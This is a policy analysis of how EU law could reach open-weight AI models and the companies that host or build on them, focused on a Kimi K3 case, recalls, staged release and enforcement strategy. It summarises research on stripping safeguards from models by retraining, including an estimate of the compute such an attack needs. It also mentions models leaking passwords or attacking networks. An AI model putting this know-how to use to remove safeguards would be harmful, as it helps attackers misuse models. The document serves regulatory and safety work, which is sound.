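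Acting sooner does not help much if somebody wants to keep the files. Meta released its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023. Within about a week, somebody had leaked it through BitTorrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another without a central server. Meta sent takedown notices to sites including Hugging Face and GitHub, but the files kept circulating, and developers built popular variants and software on the model.

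A model can also remain available when a company removes it after years of normal use. In August 2024, the AI company Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model, without giving a public reason. The previous December, Stanford researchers had found suspected child abuse images in a dataset used to train the model and had urged people to stop distributing versions without safeguards. After Runway deleted the page, volunteers posted a copy of the model on Hugging Face, and software that used the old address only had to be updated with the new one.

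These cases may exaggerate how persistent models are, because people remember popular models. An obscure model might well disappear once its developer deletes it. But the Commission would be unlikely to request a recall of a model nobody used, so the popular models are the better guide.

### What an order would still achieve

An order would most affect companies that care about the law. A European bank choosing a model would probably reject one that the Commission had asked its developer to recall, even if the order did not bind the bank. Cloud companies with large European customers might drop it for the same reason. New users would also lose the official download page and have to trust a stranger's copy, which might contain hidden changes.

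Cornelißen already advises project managers to treat a model's availability in the EU as a separate risk and to plan a fallback, such as a second supplier or a model they host themselves. An order could not switch off a self-hosted copy. Some businesses might therefore respond to the threat of recalls by downloading more open weights, which would make later recalls harder.

A public order would also put businesses on notice. If a company kept using the model and it caused the harm the Commission had described, the company would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. That might affect a negligence claim, depending on national law and the facts.

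Criminals would have little reason to stop using a recalled model, because they already ignore licence terms and the copies on their own machines would still work. A recall could take a useful model away from honest companies, including those that use it to find flaws in their own software, while attackers kept it. This is a strong argument against recalling a model whose main danger is deliberate misuse. It is weaker when the danger comes from ordinary use, because careful users would then want to stop. For example, a model might tend to delete files or leak passwords when it works as an agent.

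A recall can also cut users off from improvements. If Moonshot deleted K3's page and stopped all support, the surviving copies would never get a correction. Asking Moonshot to reduce the risk instead might do more good. It could publish a safer replacement, warn registered users about the fault and help cloud companies filter dangerous requests. Most legitimate users would probably switch if the replacement performed just as well.

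Any benefit from a recall will also fade as other models catch up. GLM-5.2 closely trailed the best closed models on UK AISI's short cyber tasks, so another developer might match K3's abilities within months even if K3 disappeared completely. Those months could still help defenders repair a known weakness.

The Commission's influence over the next release may matter more. By the time the Commission issued an order, Moonshot would probably be preparing K3's successor, which would be more capable and not yet public. If Moonshot wanted European customers for it, it might accept binding commitments to test modified copies and give the AI Office early access. If it earned little in Europe, it could refuse and publish the successor from China, and the Commission would have another fine to collect.

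### Acting before the weights are public

One way to act earlier is staged release, in which the developer hosts the model for a while, perhaps only for selected users, before publishing the weights. OpenAI used a different version of this in 2019, releasing four sizes of its GPT-2 language model between February and November, the largest last. Two graduate students published their own version of the largest model in August, so the delay gave the world less time than OpenAI had planned.

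Article 93 would work well during a hosted stage. Once the developer offers the model in the EU, the developer is a provider, and the Commission can request that it restrict the model. Because the weights are still private, the developer can comply completely. The Commission could let the hosted service continue and ask the developer only to hold back the weights.

K3 was hosted for eleven days before its weights were released. This was shorter than the minimum period for hearing a provider, so the Commission could not have completed the ordinary procedure in time even if it had started on the first day. It would have had to use an urgent measure and already have evidence of a likely infringement. A gap of two or three months between hosting and release would leave time for an evaluation and a hearing. The Act does not require any gap, so the developer would have to leave one by choice or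 promise it in a binding commitment.

Delaying the release of a model's weights also delays researchers who need them to study it, and a small company may lose customers to a competitor that publishes first. Watching a hosted model also reveals little about what people will do once they can retrain it. A developer can learn more by attacking its own model. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The copy still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" risk level.

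Other researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive retraining. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues trained models to resist attempts to restore dangerous knowledge, with promising results over hundreds of training steps. Qi and colleagues later showed that small changes to the attack, such as shuffling the training data differently, could defeat this and similar defences. A developer that relied on a single successful test would have overestimated how well its model was protected.

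Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data has worked better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove texts on biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such texts, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood, and kept their unrelated abilities.

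That is real progress, but the attack took little compute. By the Commission's formula, it required 6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8), or about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, which a single Nvidia H100 running at half its peak speed would finish in about seven hours. Most attackers would find it harder to collect 300 million tokens of relevant text than to pay for the chip. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an attacker with a good library or a search tool could get around part of the protection.

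Filtering is also less promising for cyberattacks, the danger that official testers have measured most closely in K3. Programmers need much of the same knowledge about software that attackers do, so filtering it all out would make the model much less useful to its main customers. If a model's hacking ability is the problem, the developer's surest option is to delay publishing the weights or keep them private.

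## Can the AI Act or other laws reach the hosts and users of an open-weight model?

EU law reaches most companies that host an open-weight model in Europe or build products on it, but it does not require any of them to run the dangerous-capability tests that the developer should have run. A site that stores the weights must respond to notices about illegal content, and a company that builds a product on the model must make sure the product follows the rules for AI systems. These duties are easier to enforce than a fine against a developer in Hangzhou, because most companies that owe them have offices and customers in the EU.

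### Model repositories

The AI Act does not require repositories such as Hugging Face to check the models they store. Article 2, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, but it covers importers, distributors and deployers only when they deal with AI systems. Hugging Face did not develop Kimi K3, and storing K3's weights does not make it a distributor, so it need not ask whether Moonshot tested the model or appointed a representative.

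The position is less clear when Hugging Face also runs models. Members can build small applications called Spaces, which Hugging Face hosts, and some model pages have had a box where visitors could try the model. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) notes that Hugging Face switched these boxes on by default for public models but let the model's owner change the settings. The study concludes that it is "not trivial" to decide who must comply with the Act in such cases. The person who builds a Space is probably the provider of that system. Hugging Face is a more plausible provider of the boxes, because it added the interface that turned the model into a system.

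The answer will matter more from 2 December 2026, when the AI Omnibus's ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent starts to apply. In July 2026, for *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics asked the models behind popular image-editing Hugging Face Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, and seven of the top nine did so. The group also found that 73% of the requests to Spaces it monitored were sexual, and that only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking their output. The Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026).

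That ban applies to the system, so a regulator can test a Space to see whether it breaks the law. The testing duties in Article 55 apply to the developer's conduct, and the AI Act doesn't forbid others to host a model that its developer failed to test.

### Is an untested model illegal content?

The DSA sets rules for companies that store or pass on other people's content. According to Slaughter and May's *Digital Regulation Essentials*, hosting services must let people report illegal content and have systems to remove it. Online platforms, which are hosting services that also show content to the public, must handle complaints about their decisions as well. Hugging Face appears to accept that the DSA applies to it. Its content policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, offers EU users the out-of-court dispute settlement that the DSA provides for.

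Under Article 16 of the DSA, anyone can send a host a notice that identifies a page and explains why its content is illegal. The host must consider the notice carefully and promptly. It can refuse to act, but it then risks becoming liable for the content. A host is normally not liable for illegal content that it does not know about. A notice can end that protection, but only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

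The DSA defines illegal content broadly, as information that breaks EU or national law either in itself or in relation to an activity, such as selling a product. Weights are information, and placing an untested systemic-risk model on the market breaks EU law, so one could argue that the weights are illegal content.

I doubt that this argument would succeed without a prior decision against the developer. Suppose someone reports K3 to Hugging Face because Moonshot did not test it properly. Hugging Face would need a detailed legal examination to work out how much computation went into training K3, whether Moonshot had placed it on the EU market, and whether its tests reflected the state of the art. A notice that enclosed a Commission decision finding a breach would be much stronger, at least against Moonshot's own page. It would be weaker against a copy uploaded by a volunteer, who has no testing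 duties.

Courts and authorities can also order a host to act against illegal content. Article 9 of the DSA sets out what such an order must contain, but the power to issue it has to come from another law. The Commission's power to have a model withdrawn covers only providers. But when national product-safety authorities have no other effective way to remove a serious risk, they can require a website operator to take down content about a product and, if the operator refuses, have access to the site restricted. The AI Act extends this power to AI systems, so an authority might use it against a page offering a dangerous application. It is doubtful whether the power covers a page that offers only weights.

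Criminal law may apply to people who distribute some modified models. EU countries must criminalise intentionally distributing software designed or adapted primarily for attacks on computer systems, if the distributor intends others to use it for such attacks. K3 has too many ordinary uses to fit that description, but a version retrained for hacking and advertised to criminals might.

None of these laws lets a regulator require Hugging Face to screen every upload, because the DSA forbids general monitoring duties. Hugging Face could still choose to do more. Its first terms of service, from May 2021, contained little about moderation but let it remove anything at its "sole discretion" (*Moderating Model Marketplaces*, 2023). It could ask developers of very large models to link to their test results, and it could display a notice when a developer had none. These steps would not make a model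 safer, but a company choosing between two models would see which developer had published evidence.

### Cloud companies

Most European users of K3 would access it through a cloud company, whose duties under the AI Act depend on what it sells.

| What the cloud company does with K3 | Likely role under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Rents out a server on which a customer installs K3 | None |
| Sells access to K3 through a programming interface | Unclear, possibly none |
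| Offers a chatbot built on K3 under its own name | Provider of an AI system |
| Uses another firm's K3-based product in its own work | Deployer |

The second row matters most. The cloud company did not develop K3 and so is not the model's provider. It might be the provider of a system if the filters and other software it adds count as turning the model into one. If they do not, the company through which thousands of European businesses use K3 may have no duties under the Act at all. (A company that builds a product on a model whose developer has excluded the EU may become the model's provider, as explained earlier.)

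The DSA does not fill this gap. It protects hosts from liability for content that their customers store, so a cloud company that chose K3 for its own catalogue probably could not rely on that protection. The company could then be liable if another law made it responsible for harm, but losing the protection would not create a duty to test the model.

This is a missed opportunity, because a cloud company has the control that an open-weight developer gives up. It can filter requests for help with cyberattacks, keep logs and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. It cannot delete a criminal's private copy, but many would-be attackers would have to rent hardware to run a model as large as K3. A company that only rents out servers sees much less of what its customers do, so these measures work best where the company runs the model itself.

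### Companies that build products on the model

If a German company uses K3 to build a tool that ranks job applicants, it is the provider of a high-risk AI system. It will have to manage the system's risks, document it, and test its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The AI Omnibus delayed these duties until 2 December 2027. Because the tests concern the tool's purpose, the company must check for unfair rankings but need not test whether K3 can hack into a bank.

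If the company instead builds a chatbot that answers questions about train times, it has far fewer duties. It must tell people they are talking to a machine and mark generated content as artificial.

The maker of the recruitment tool will need information that only the model's developer has. It can test K3 for unfair treatment of women, but it cannot reconstruct the training data to find out where any unfairness came from. Article 53 normally requires the developer to supply information to companies that build on its model, but open-source developers are exempt unless their model is classed as posing systemic risk.

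Article 25(4) of the Act offers another route by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will give. People who publish free and open-source components are exempt, but the exemption expressly excludes general-purpose models. On paper, Moonshot would have to sign such an agreement with the German company even though anyone can download K3's weights.

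In practice, the German company downloads a file and never speaks to Moonshot. In July 2026, the European Union added breaches of Article 25(4) to the list of offences that carry fines. Both companies have a duty to make the agreement that the article requires, but only the German one is easy to fine. The new penalty could therefore punish a European company because a Chinese one did not respond to its requests for an agreement.

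Three other EU laws give companies a reason to ask for evidence from the developer of a model they use, but none requires the developer to have tested it for dangerous capabilities. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in December 2024 that a company deploying a model should assess whether its developer trained it on unlawfully processed personal data. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products to exercise due diligence over outside components, including open-source ones. The new Product Liability Directive can also make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective component it chose to include.

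### What national authorities can do

National market surveillance authorities supervise the recruitment tool. They can demand documents, test the system, and order the company to correct it or take it off the market. Such an order would work, since the company is in Germany and runs the tool on servers it controls. But it wouldn't affect any other use of K3.

Under *Article 75* of the AI Act, as amended (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the AI Office alone supervises most systems that developers build on their own models, such as chatbots. The Office could impose daily penalties if DeepSeek ignored a formal demand about its app, and it has product-safety powers that can reach a website or app store, but it has neither option for DeepSeek's weights.

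A national authority that cannot finish a case because it lacks information about the model can send a reasoned request to the AI Office under Article 75(3). The Office must supply whatever information it considers relevant within 30 days. This works if the Office has the developer's documentation or can get it, but the authority will learn little if Moonshot has ignored the Office too. The procedure also covers only high-risk systems, so it will be of limited use before December 2027.

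Article 88(2) is broader. It lets a national authority ask the Commission to use its powers over models when the authority needs that help to do its own job. In response, the Commission could evaluate K3 using the public weights. The results would be useful to authorities in all 27 EU countries.

Many countries were slow to prepare for this work. Member states had until August 2025 to name a national contact point, but only eight of the 27 were on the Commission's list by March 2026, according to Marcelin.

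### DeepSeek's app in Italy and Germany

Privacy law offers the best evidence of what happens when regulators turn to intermediaries. DeepSeek removed its app from the Italian app stores before Italy's ban of January 2025. But Christakis and Raj report that the website still worked and registered users could still use the service, so the data protection authority banned the company from processing Italian users' data.

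DeepSeek added a section on European users' rights to its privacy policy in February 2025, probably in part because of the ban. But in January 2026, the ban remained in force and the policy still did not clearly let Europeans refuse to have their conversations used for training.

Germany tried to act through the app stores. On 6 May 2025, the Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) asked DeepSeek to meet the legal conditions for sending personal data to China, stop sending it, or withdraw its app from the German stores. DeepSeek did not comply. According to The Edge Singapore, the commissioner, Meike Kamp, decided against a fine because she could not have enforced it in China. On 27 June, her office instead sent DSA notices to the Irish companies that run Apple's and Google's app stores, reporting the app as illegal content.

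Apple and Google both refused to block the app. The Berlin Data Protection Commissioner's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, announced a complaint against the refusals and mentioned out-of-court dispute settlement as a possible next step. The app was still in the German stores in January 2026.

The refusals were defensible. Theodore Christakis, a law professor, argues in an article summarised by the Cross-Border Data Forum that the notices rested on a weak claim. Berlin objected to an illegal "transfer" of data to China, but under European guidelines a foreign company that collects data directly from users does not legally "transfer" it. He adds that other privacy rules may still apply. An app store can hardly be expected to readily recognise that an app is illegal when specialists disagree about it. A notice about missing safety tests would be even harder to assess.

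Neither country's action applied to the downloadable weights, so people in Rome and Berlin could still download R1 and run it on their own machines. Doing so arguably improved privacy, because their conversations would stay off DeepSeek's servers. Luxembourg's regulator advised people not to install the model's files in their IT systems, but the advice was not binding. For dangerous capabilities, local copies are the harder problem because nobody can monitor how people use them.

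### Why South Korea got further

South Korea's privacy regulator emailed DeepSeek on 31 January 2025, when the company had no representative there either. DeepSeek withdrew its app from Korean stores on 15 February at the regulator's request, though existing users could keep using it. Over the following weeks it appointed a local representative, introduced an age check, and let users opt out of having their conversations used for training. It also stopped sending the text of users' conversations to a company linked to ByteDance. The app returned on 28 April, and the regulator planned follow-up inspections at least twice a year.

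Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the Korean regulator's reputation for tough enforcement and partly to DeepSeek's commercial interests. The regulator also gave DeepSeek an incentive by letting it return to the app stores once it had made the changes. As far as is publicly known, Italy's ban gave the company less incentive to change.

The AI Office could try the same approach, but its demands would be harder to meet than rewriting a privacy policy or adding an age check, which DeepSeek could do in a few weeks. DeepSeek could not run a pre-release test on weights that people had already downloaded, and testing its next model well would cost far more than a new privacy policy.

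### Government devices and public contracts

Several European governments have restricted their own staff's use of DeepSeek. Belgium ordered federal staff to uninstall the app in February 2025, the Dutch government banned it from civil servants' devices over fears of espionage, and the Czech government banned it in state administration. These bans protect government data but do little to prevent cyberattacks or biological weapons, because the people who might misuse a model in those ways would not be using government devices.

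Bans can cover weights as well as apps. In August 2025, the University of Idaho, acting on requirements from the US Department of Energy, prohibited DeepSeek's products, including its downloadable open-weight models, on devices that the department owned. Such a ban is practical where one organisation controls the machines.

Public contracts could do more to get models tested. EU procurement law lets a buyer set requirements that are linked to what it is buying, proportionate, and the same for every bidder. A ministry that wanted an AI assistant for its cybersecurity team could ask bidders for test results on the underlying model, including tests of modified copies. It could accept tests by the developer, the bidder or an independent laboratory, so a bidder using K3 could still compete even if Moonshot supplied no results.

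Excluding Chinese models by name would be riskier, because the bidder for an AI contract would often be a European software company using a Chinese model, and that company has full rights as a bidder. A Chinese bidder does not, because China has no procurement agreement with the EU. In March 2025, in a case involving the Chinese train maker CRRC Qingdao Sifang, the EU's Court of Justice held that bidders from countries without such an agreement cannot claim equal treatment.

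### Does this put the burden on the wrong people?

A critic could say that all these measures shift the burden of missing tests from the developer to people less able to bear it. Moonshot has the training records, researchers and hardware, but a software company with ten employees has none of these and cannot tell whether K3 would help someone make a pathogen. Similarly, several privacy regulators warned the public directly about DeepSeek's app, and the Dutch authority said users might themselves be responsible if they uploaded other people's data. Christakis and Raj see these warnings as shifting risk management from the state to the individual.

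Another drawback is that a small company facing awkward questions about an open-weight model may buy access to an American closed one instead. Christakis and Raj make a similar point about DeepSeek, arguing that European enforcement against it helped American competitors.

The best reply is that nobody has to repeat the developer's tests. A company can choose a model that somebody has already tested, and one published evaluation can serve thousands of companies. The Commission's Joint Research Centre is running Chinese models, so it could publish results that small companies would only need to read. Large cloud companies also have considerable resources, including security teams and revenue from each request, and some build frontier models themselves.

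I find the objection convincing for small product makers but mostly unconvincing for large cloud companies and governments. It would be reasonable to expect a cloud company to read the official tests of K3 and filter the most dangerous requests before selling access to it. Asking the same of a start-up that uses K3 to summarise invoices would add paperwork but very little safety.

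## Should the AI Office press open-weight developers hard?

As far as is publicly known, by early December 2026 the Commission had used only the mildest of its powers over general-purpose models, the request for information. Some campaigners and members of the European Parliament want it to move on to evaluations, removal from the market and fines. Others fear that European companies would then lose cheap models they can run themselves, just as American suppliers have started to look unreliable. A third group thinks Europe should depend on neither the United States nor China, but that doesn't settle how strict the AI Office should be in the meantime.

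### The case for strict enforcement

In autumn 2026, three policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter asking EU leaders to enforce the rules for frontier models in full. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), they want the Commission to follow up its requests with "the full escalation ladder, from evaluations to market removal and fines". The newsletter also reports that Axel Voss, a German conservative in the Parliament, has said enforcement is "not on the level" he would like.

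The Commission faced this kind of pressure before it had these powers. In the March 2025 *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei and Artigas (2025) joined other negotiators of the AI Act in asking the Commission to reject any Code of Practice that failed to protect society against systemic risks.

The case for strict enforcement depends on current models being dangerous. The open letter cites the cyberattack abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and incidents in which AI systems attacked European computer systems, but the best-known examples involve closed American models. The best evidence that open-weight models are dangerous is the British and American test in which Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. There is much less public evidence on biological weapons.

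CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that one DeepSeek model complied with every request from American government testers for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Determined attackers can train a model to stop refusing, so this difference matters mainly for people who use the model unmodified.

Supporters of strict enforcement can also appeal to fairness. OpenAI and Anthropic answered the Commission's questions and may now face formal investigations, while Moonshot has not publicly shown that it meets even the easier duties. If the Office accepts this, developers will do better by staying silent than by cooperating. The public record supports this argument, although some Chinese companies have received requests and may have answered them privately.

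It is harder to show that skipping the tests gives a developer a large commercial advantage. Judging by UK AISI's figures, running a test costs little. Skilled testers cost far more, but testing still can't explain why some Chinese models cost a small fraction of what American ones do. A developer that skips tests probably gains more from releasing its model a few weeks earlier than from the money it saves.

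CSIS's *DeepSeek*, a 2025 analysis by another Washington think tank, reports that European regulators also feared DeepSeek's success would encourage other companies to cut corners on safeguards. The evidence since then is mixed. Z.ai planned to delay releasing its GLM-5.3 weights for security checks, and Moonshot limited the cyberattack abilities of a later Kimi model, but outsiders cannot tell how much either step achieved.

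Pressing a developer hard only works if it has something to lose, and Moonshot may soon have more to lose. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Moonshot was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting K3 and wanted up to 30% of the revenue from it. All three companies have signed the Code of Practice and have large European businesses. A public finding against Moonshot might lead them to ask for its test results before agreeing to a deal.

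### The case for restraint

The economic argument for restraint is that European companies save a lot of money with Chinese models. The Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3, Huxiu reports. In November, Huxiu described a Mistral customer that switched to Qwen, GLM and Kimi, running on European servers, and halved its costs. These are individual cases, and companies that saved little have no reason to advertise it, but the price gap is real.

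There is less evidence that European business as a whole relies on these models. Only 20% of EU companies used AI in 2025. Nolan cites data from Ramp, an American company that handles business spending. Among Ramp customers that buy AI, the share paying for platforms that offer open-source and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July. These figures probably miss companies that run downloaded weights on their own machines, and they are weak evidence about Europe. In July, Chinese models held four of the top five places on OpenRouter's weekly ranking, according to Lingua Sinica, a site that studies Chinese media. But the top model, Tencent's Hy3, was free on OpenRouter for much of that month.

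The other worry is whether models will stay available. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut the models down worldwide, according to The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models*. Huxiu reports that the suspension lasted 18 days. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the American order and advertised it as a model that any company could download and run on its own hardware.

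The suspension shows that relying on American suppliers is a real danger, and a downloaded model protects against it. GLM-5.2 is also a fairly good replacement. Barczentewicz, in *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, put it five to six months behind the strongest models then released and expected to manage most of his usual tasks with it. A model can offer both benefits and still be properly tested by its developer, since testing makes it no easier for Washington to switch off.

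Researchers and open-source organisations make a different case for restraint. In 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and three other groups asked for proportionate requirements suited to open development. *Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own*, from the German research organisation Helmholtz, argues that scientists can study how to build a robust model only if the whole process is open. This argument supports restraint towards projects like the Swiss model Apertus more than towards K3, since Moonshot published K3's weights but not its training data.

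In August 2026, American technology companies published an open letter, hosted by Microsoft (2026), that praises open weights for making advanced AI "more accessible, adaptable, and widely available". CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* reports that the companies were resisting a possible American ban on open weights and that OpenAI signed a few days later. Such a ban would go much further than Article 55, which lets a developer publish once it has assessed and reduced the risks. OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing its weights.

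Not all open-source advocates want lenient enforcement. The Mozilla Foundation, which promotes open-source software, helped write the March 2026 study that criticised large developers for not publishing training-data summaries. Apertus ranked first in the study, which suggests that an open developer can do the paperwork well.

Some business leaders object to EU rules more broadly. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter from 59 people in science, technology and business, lists "Simplification over Suffocation" as the first of its five priorities. Their complaint may be fair about other parts of the Act, but Article 55 applies to only a few developers, most of them outside Europe.

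Considering each of the Office's powers separately resolves much of the disagreement. The Office could demand test records, evaluate the public weights and fine a developer that refused to answer without depriving any European company of a model it already uses, though some cautious customers might choose to drop a model under investigation. Removal from the market is the power that could hurt European users, and it is also the least effective against weights that thousands of people have already copied. The case for restraint is therefore a convincing argument against withdrawing current models, but a weak one against asking developers how they tested them.

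### Depending on neither country

Huxiu reports that Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, thinks Chinese open models have never been more attractive to Europe but says Europe cannot depend on them. *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, by CFG, another Brussels think tank, warns that adopting Chinese models uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another". In *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models*, Küsters accepts that Chinese models are cheap and nearly as capable as American ones but sees the choice of partner as a question of security.

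An American company can switch off a hosted model overnight, as Anthropic did. A Chinese developer can't switch off weights that a German company has downloaded, but it can keep its next model private, and the German company would then fall further behind every few months.

Removing a supplier late can be expensive. In an article on Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, Lawfare reports that the US Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks. Approved costs later rose to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished. Models are easier to replace than phone masts, as Mistral found when its customer left. The comparison with Huawei fits better where a company has retrained a model on its own data and built products around it.

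Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, wants Europe to build its own frontier models. He points out that European companies pay American cloud and software firms more than €260 billion a year, according to Huxiu. Mensch has a commercial interest because Mistral sells an alternative to American models, and the figure is weak evidence of dependence on those models because it covers far more than AI. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, Caffarra (2026) objects to the idea that Europe should accept almost any terms for access to American frontier models.

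Building a European alternative would take years. CFG estimates that Europe hosts 5–6% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with about 75% in the United States. Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) says Europe has no globally significant AI chip designer, and leaves open whether an open-source strategy could make Europe independent or only less dependent.

The EU has so far worried more about the United States. *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, from GMF, an American foundation that works on transatlantic relations, describes a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act that would grade AI and cloud services by how far a foreign supplier could cut them off. A Chinese model running on a European server might score well even if nobody had tested it for dangerous capabilities. When the EU buys AI for itself, it would need to consider such testing separately from the risk of being cut off.

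### How developers and governments might respond

A developer under pressure could exclude the EU in its licence, as Tencent did for one image model. A company with few European customers would lose little revenue by leaving. Nolan's figures imply that DeepSeek earned only about $7 million in 2025, so the €15 million limit on fines was more than double its annual revenue. (The Commission must keep any fine proportionate, so it would be unlikely to go that high.) But Tencent and Meta both dropped their European restrictions for major releases in the summer of 2026, when the Commission's new powers were weeks away or already in force. The Act alone has evidently not driven them out, though nobody yet knows how developers would react to a first fine.

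American pressure is a more serious threat to enforcement in general. In December 2025, the US trade representative's office threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies over the EU's technology rules, and named Mistral, SAP and Siemens among the possible targets. Washington is unlikely to retaliate on behalf of Moonshot, which it accuses of copying an American model, but it might well do so for Meta, which also publishes weights and has not signed the Code. The Office could avoid that conflict by pursuing only Chinese developers, but it would then be applying the law by nationality and could no longer make its fairness argument.

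China could also restrict exports of its best models, as it has already proposed. Huxiu suggests that developers who promote their weights heavily in Europe might hasten this. The Decoder reports that in May 2026 an expert panel discussed keeping the most sensitive Chinese models in the country, and that officials then held talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. All of this came before the Commission could fine anyone, which suggests that Beijing is deciding on other grounds. Lenient EU enforcement would therefore be a poor way to keep access to Chinese models.

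China also has reasons to keep exporting its models. Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* argues that Beijing cares more about spreading Chinese AI widely than about reaching superintelligence first, and sees open weights as a way to do that. If so, China has some interest in foreign buyers trusting its models, and published safety tests would help build that trust.

### Could cooperation do better?

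Direct talks might get the Office information that Chinese law makes difficult to obtain by formal request. Product safety provides a modest precedent. Since 2006, the Commission has passed warnings about dangerous Chinese consumer goods to the Chinese authorities, which can trace the manufacturer and report back. A similar arrangement for AI could start with technical matters, such as how to test a model after someone has removed its refusals.

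In *Europe's AI 'awakening moment'*, Yao and Huang, two scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, argue that Europe should judge technology by its technical characteristics, not its nationality, and propose joint pilot projects in non-sensitive sectors. Their principle supports Article 55, which requires the same evidence from every developer. The principle also means that Chinese developers must provide that evidence.

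China's own rules are only a partial substitute. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. An accompanying technical document from 2024 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a refusal rate of at least 95% on questions the model should refuse. Many of the listed risks concern political content, discrimination and privacy. A model that can attack a company network could still pass, and the rules do not cover someone who only publishes weights for use abroad. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for cyberattack and self-replication are a better starting point for shared work.

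Relations between the two governments make progress doubtful. Gómez-Hernández and García García write that the EU and China once laid foundations for cooperation on AI but now compete over forums and coalitions. China has proposed a world AI organisation based in Shanghai. Uuk reports that the EU backs a different plan, led by Finland and Norway and signed by 20 other countries, for an international monitoring body. The open letter's signatories favour Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board. The Trump administration opposes international regulation, but EU officials hope that the Democrats' midterm victory will make a global agreement easier.

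A monitoring body that did not include the United States and China could not require American or Chinese developers to give it access to closed models or hand over test records. But it could begin with open-weight models, which it could download without permission. Small countries would benefit most, since few can afford their own testing institute.

Voluntary promises work less well for open-weight models. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call, a French initiative on AI safety, in November 2026. The initiative includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms, which Mistral cannot keep for the weights it has published. CeSIA complained that the initiative lacked means of enforcement.

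Cooperation would probably work best alongside enforcement. DeepSeek changed its practices in South Korea when the regulator combined a demand with a way back into the app stores. The AI Office could offer something similar by publicly confirming that it had seen adequate tests of a model. European banks and ministries would value that confirmation when choosing a supplier. But developers would have little reason to seek it if the Office treated them no differently from those that had never tested their models.
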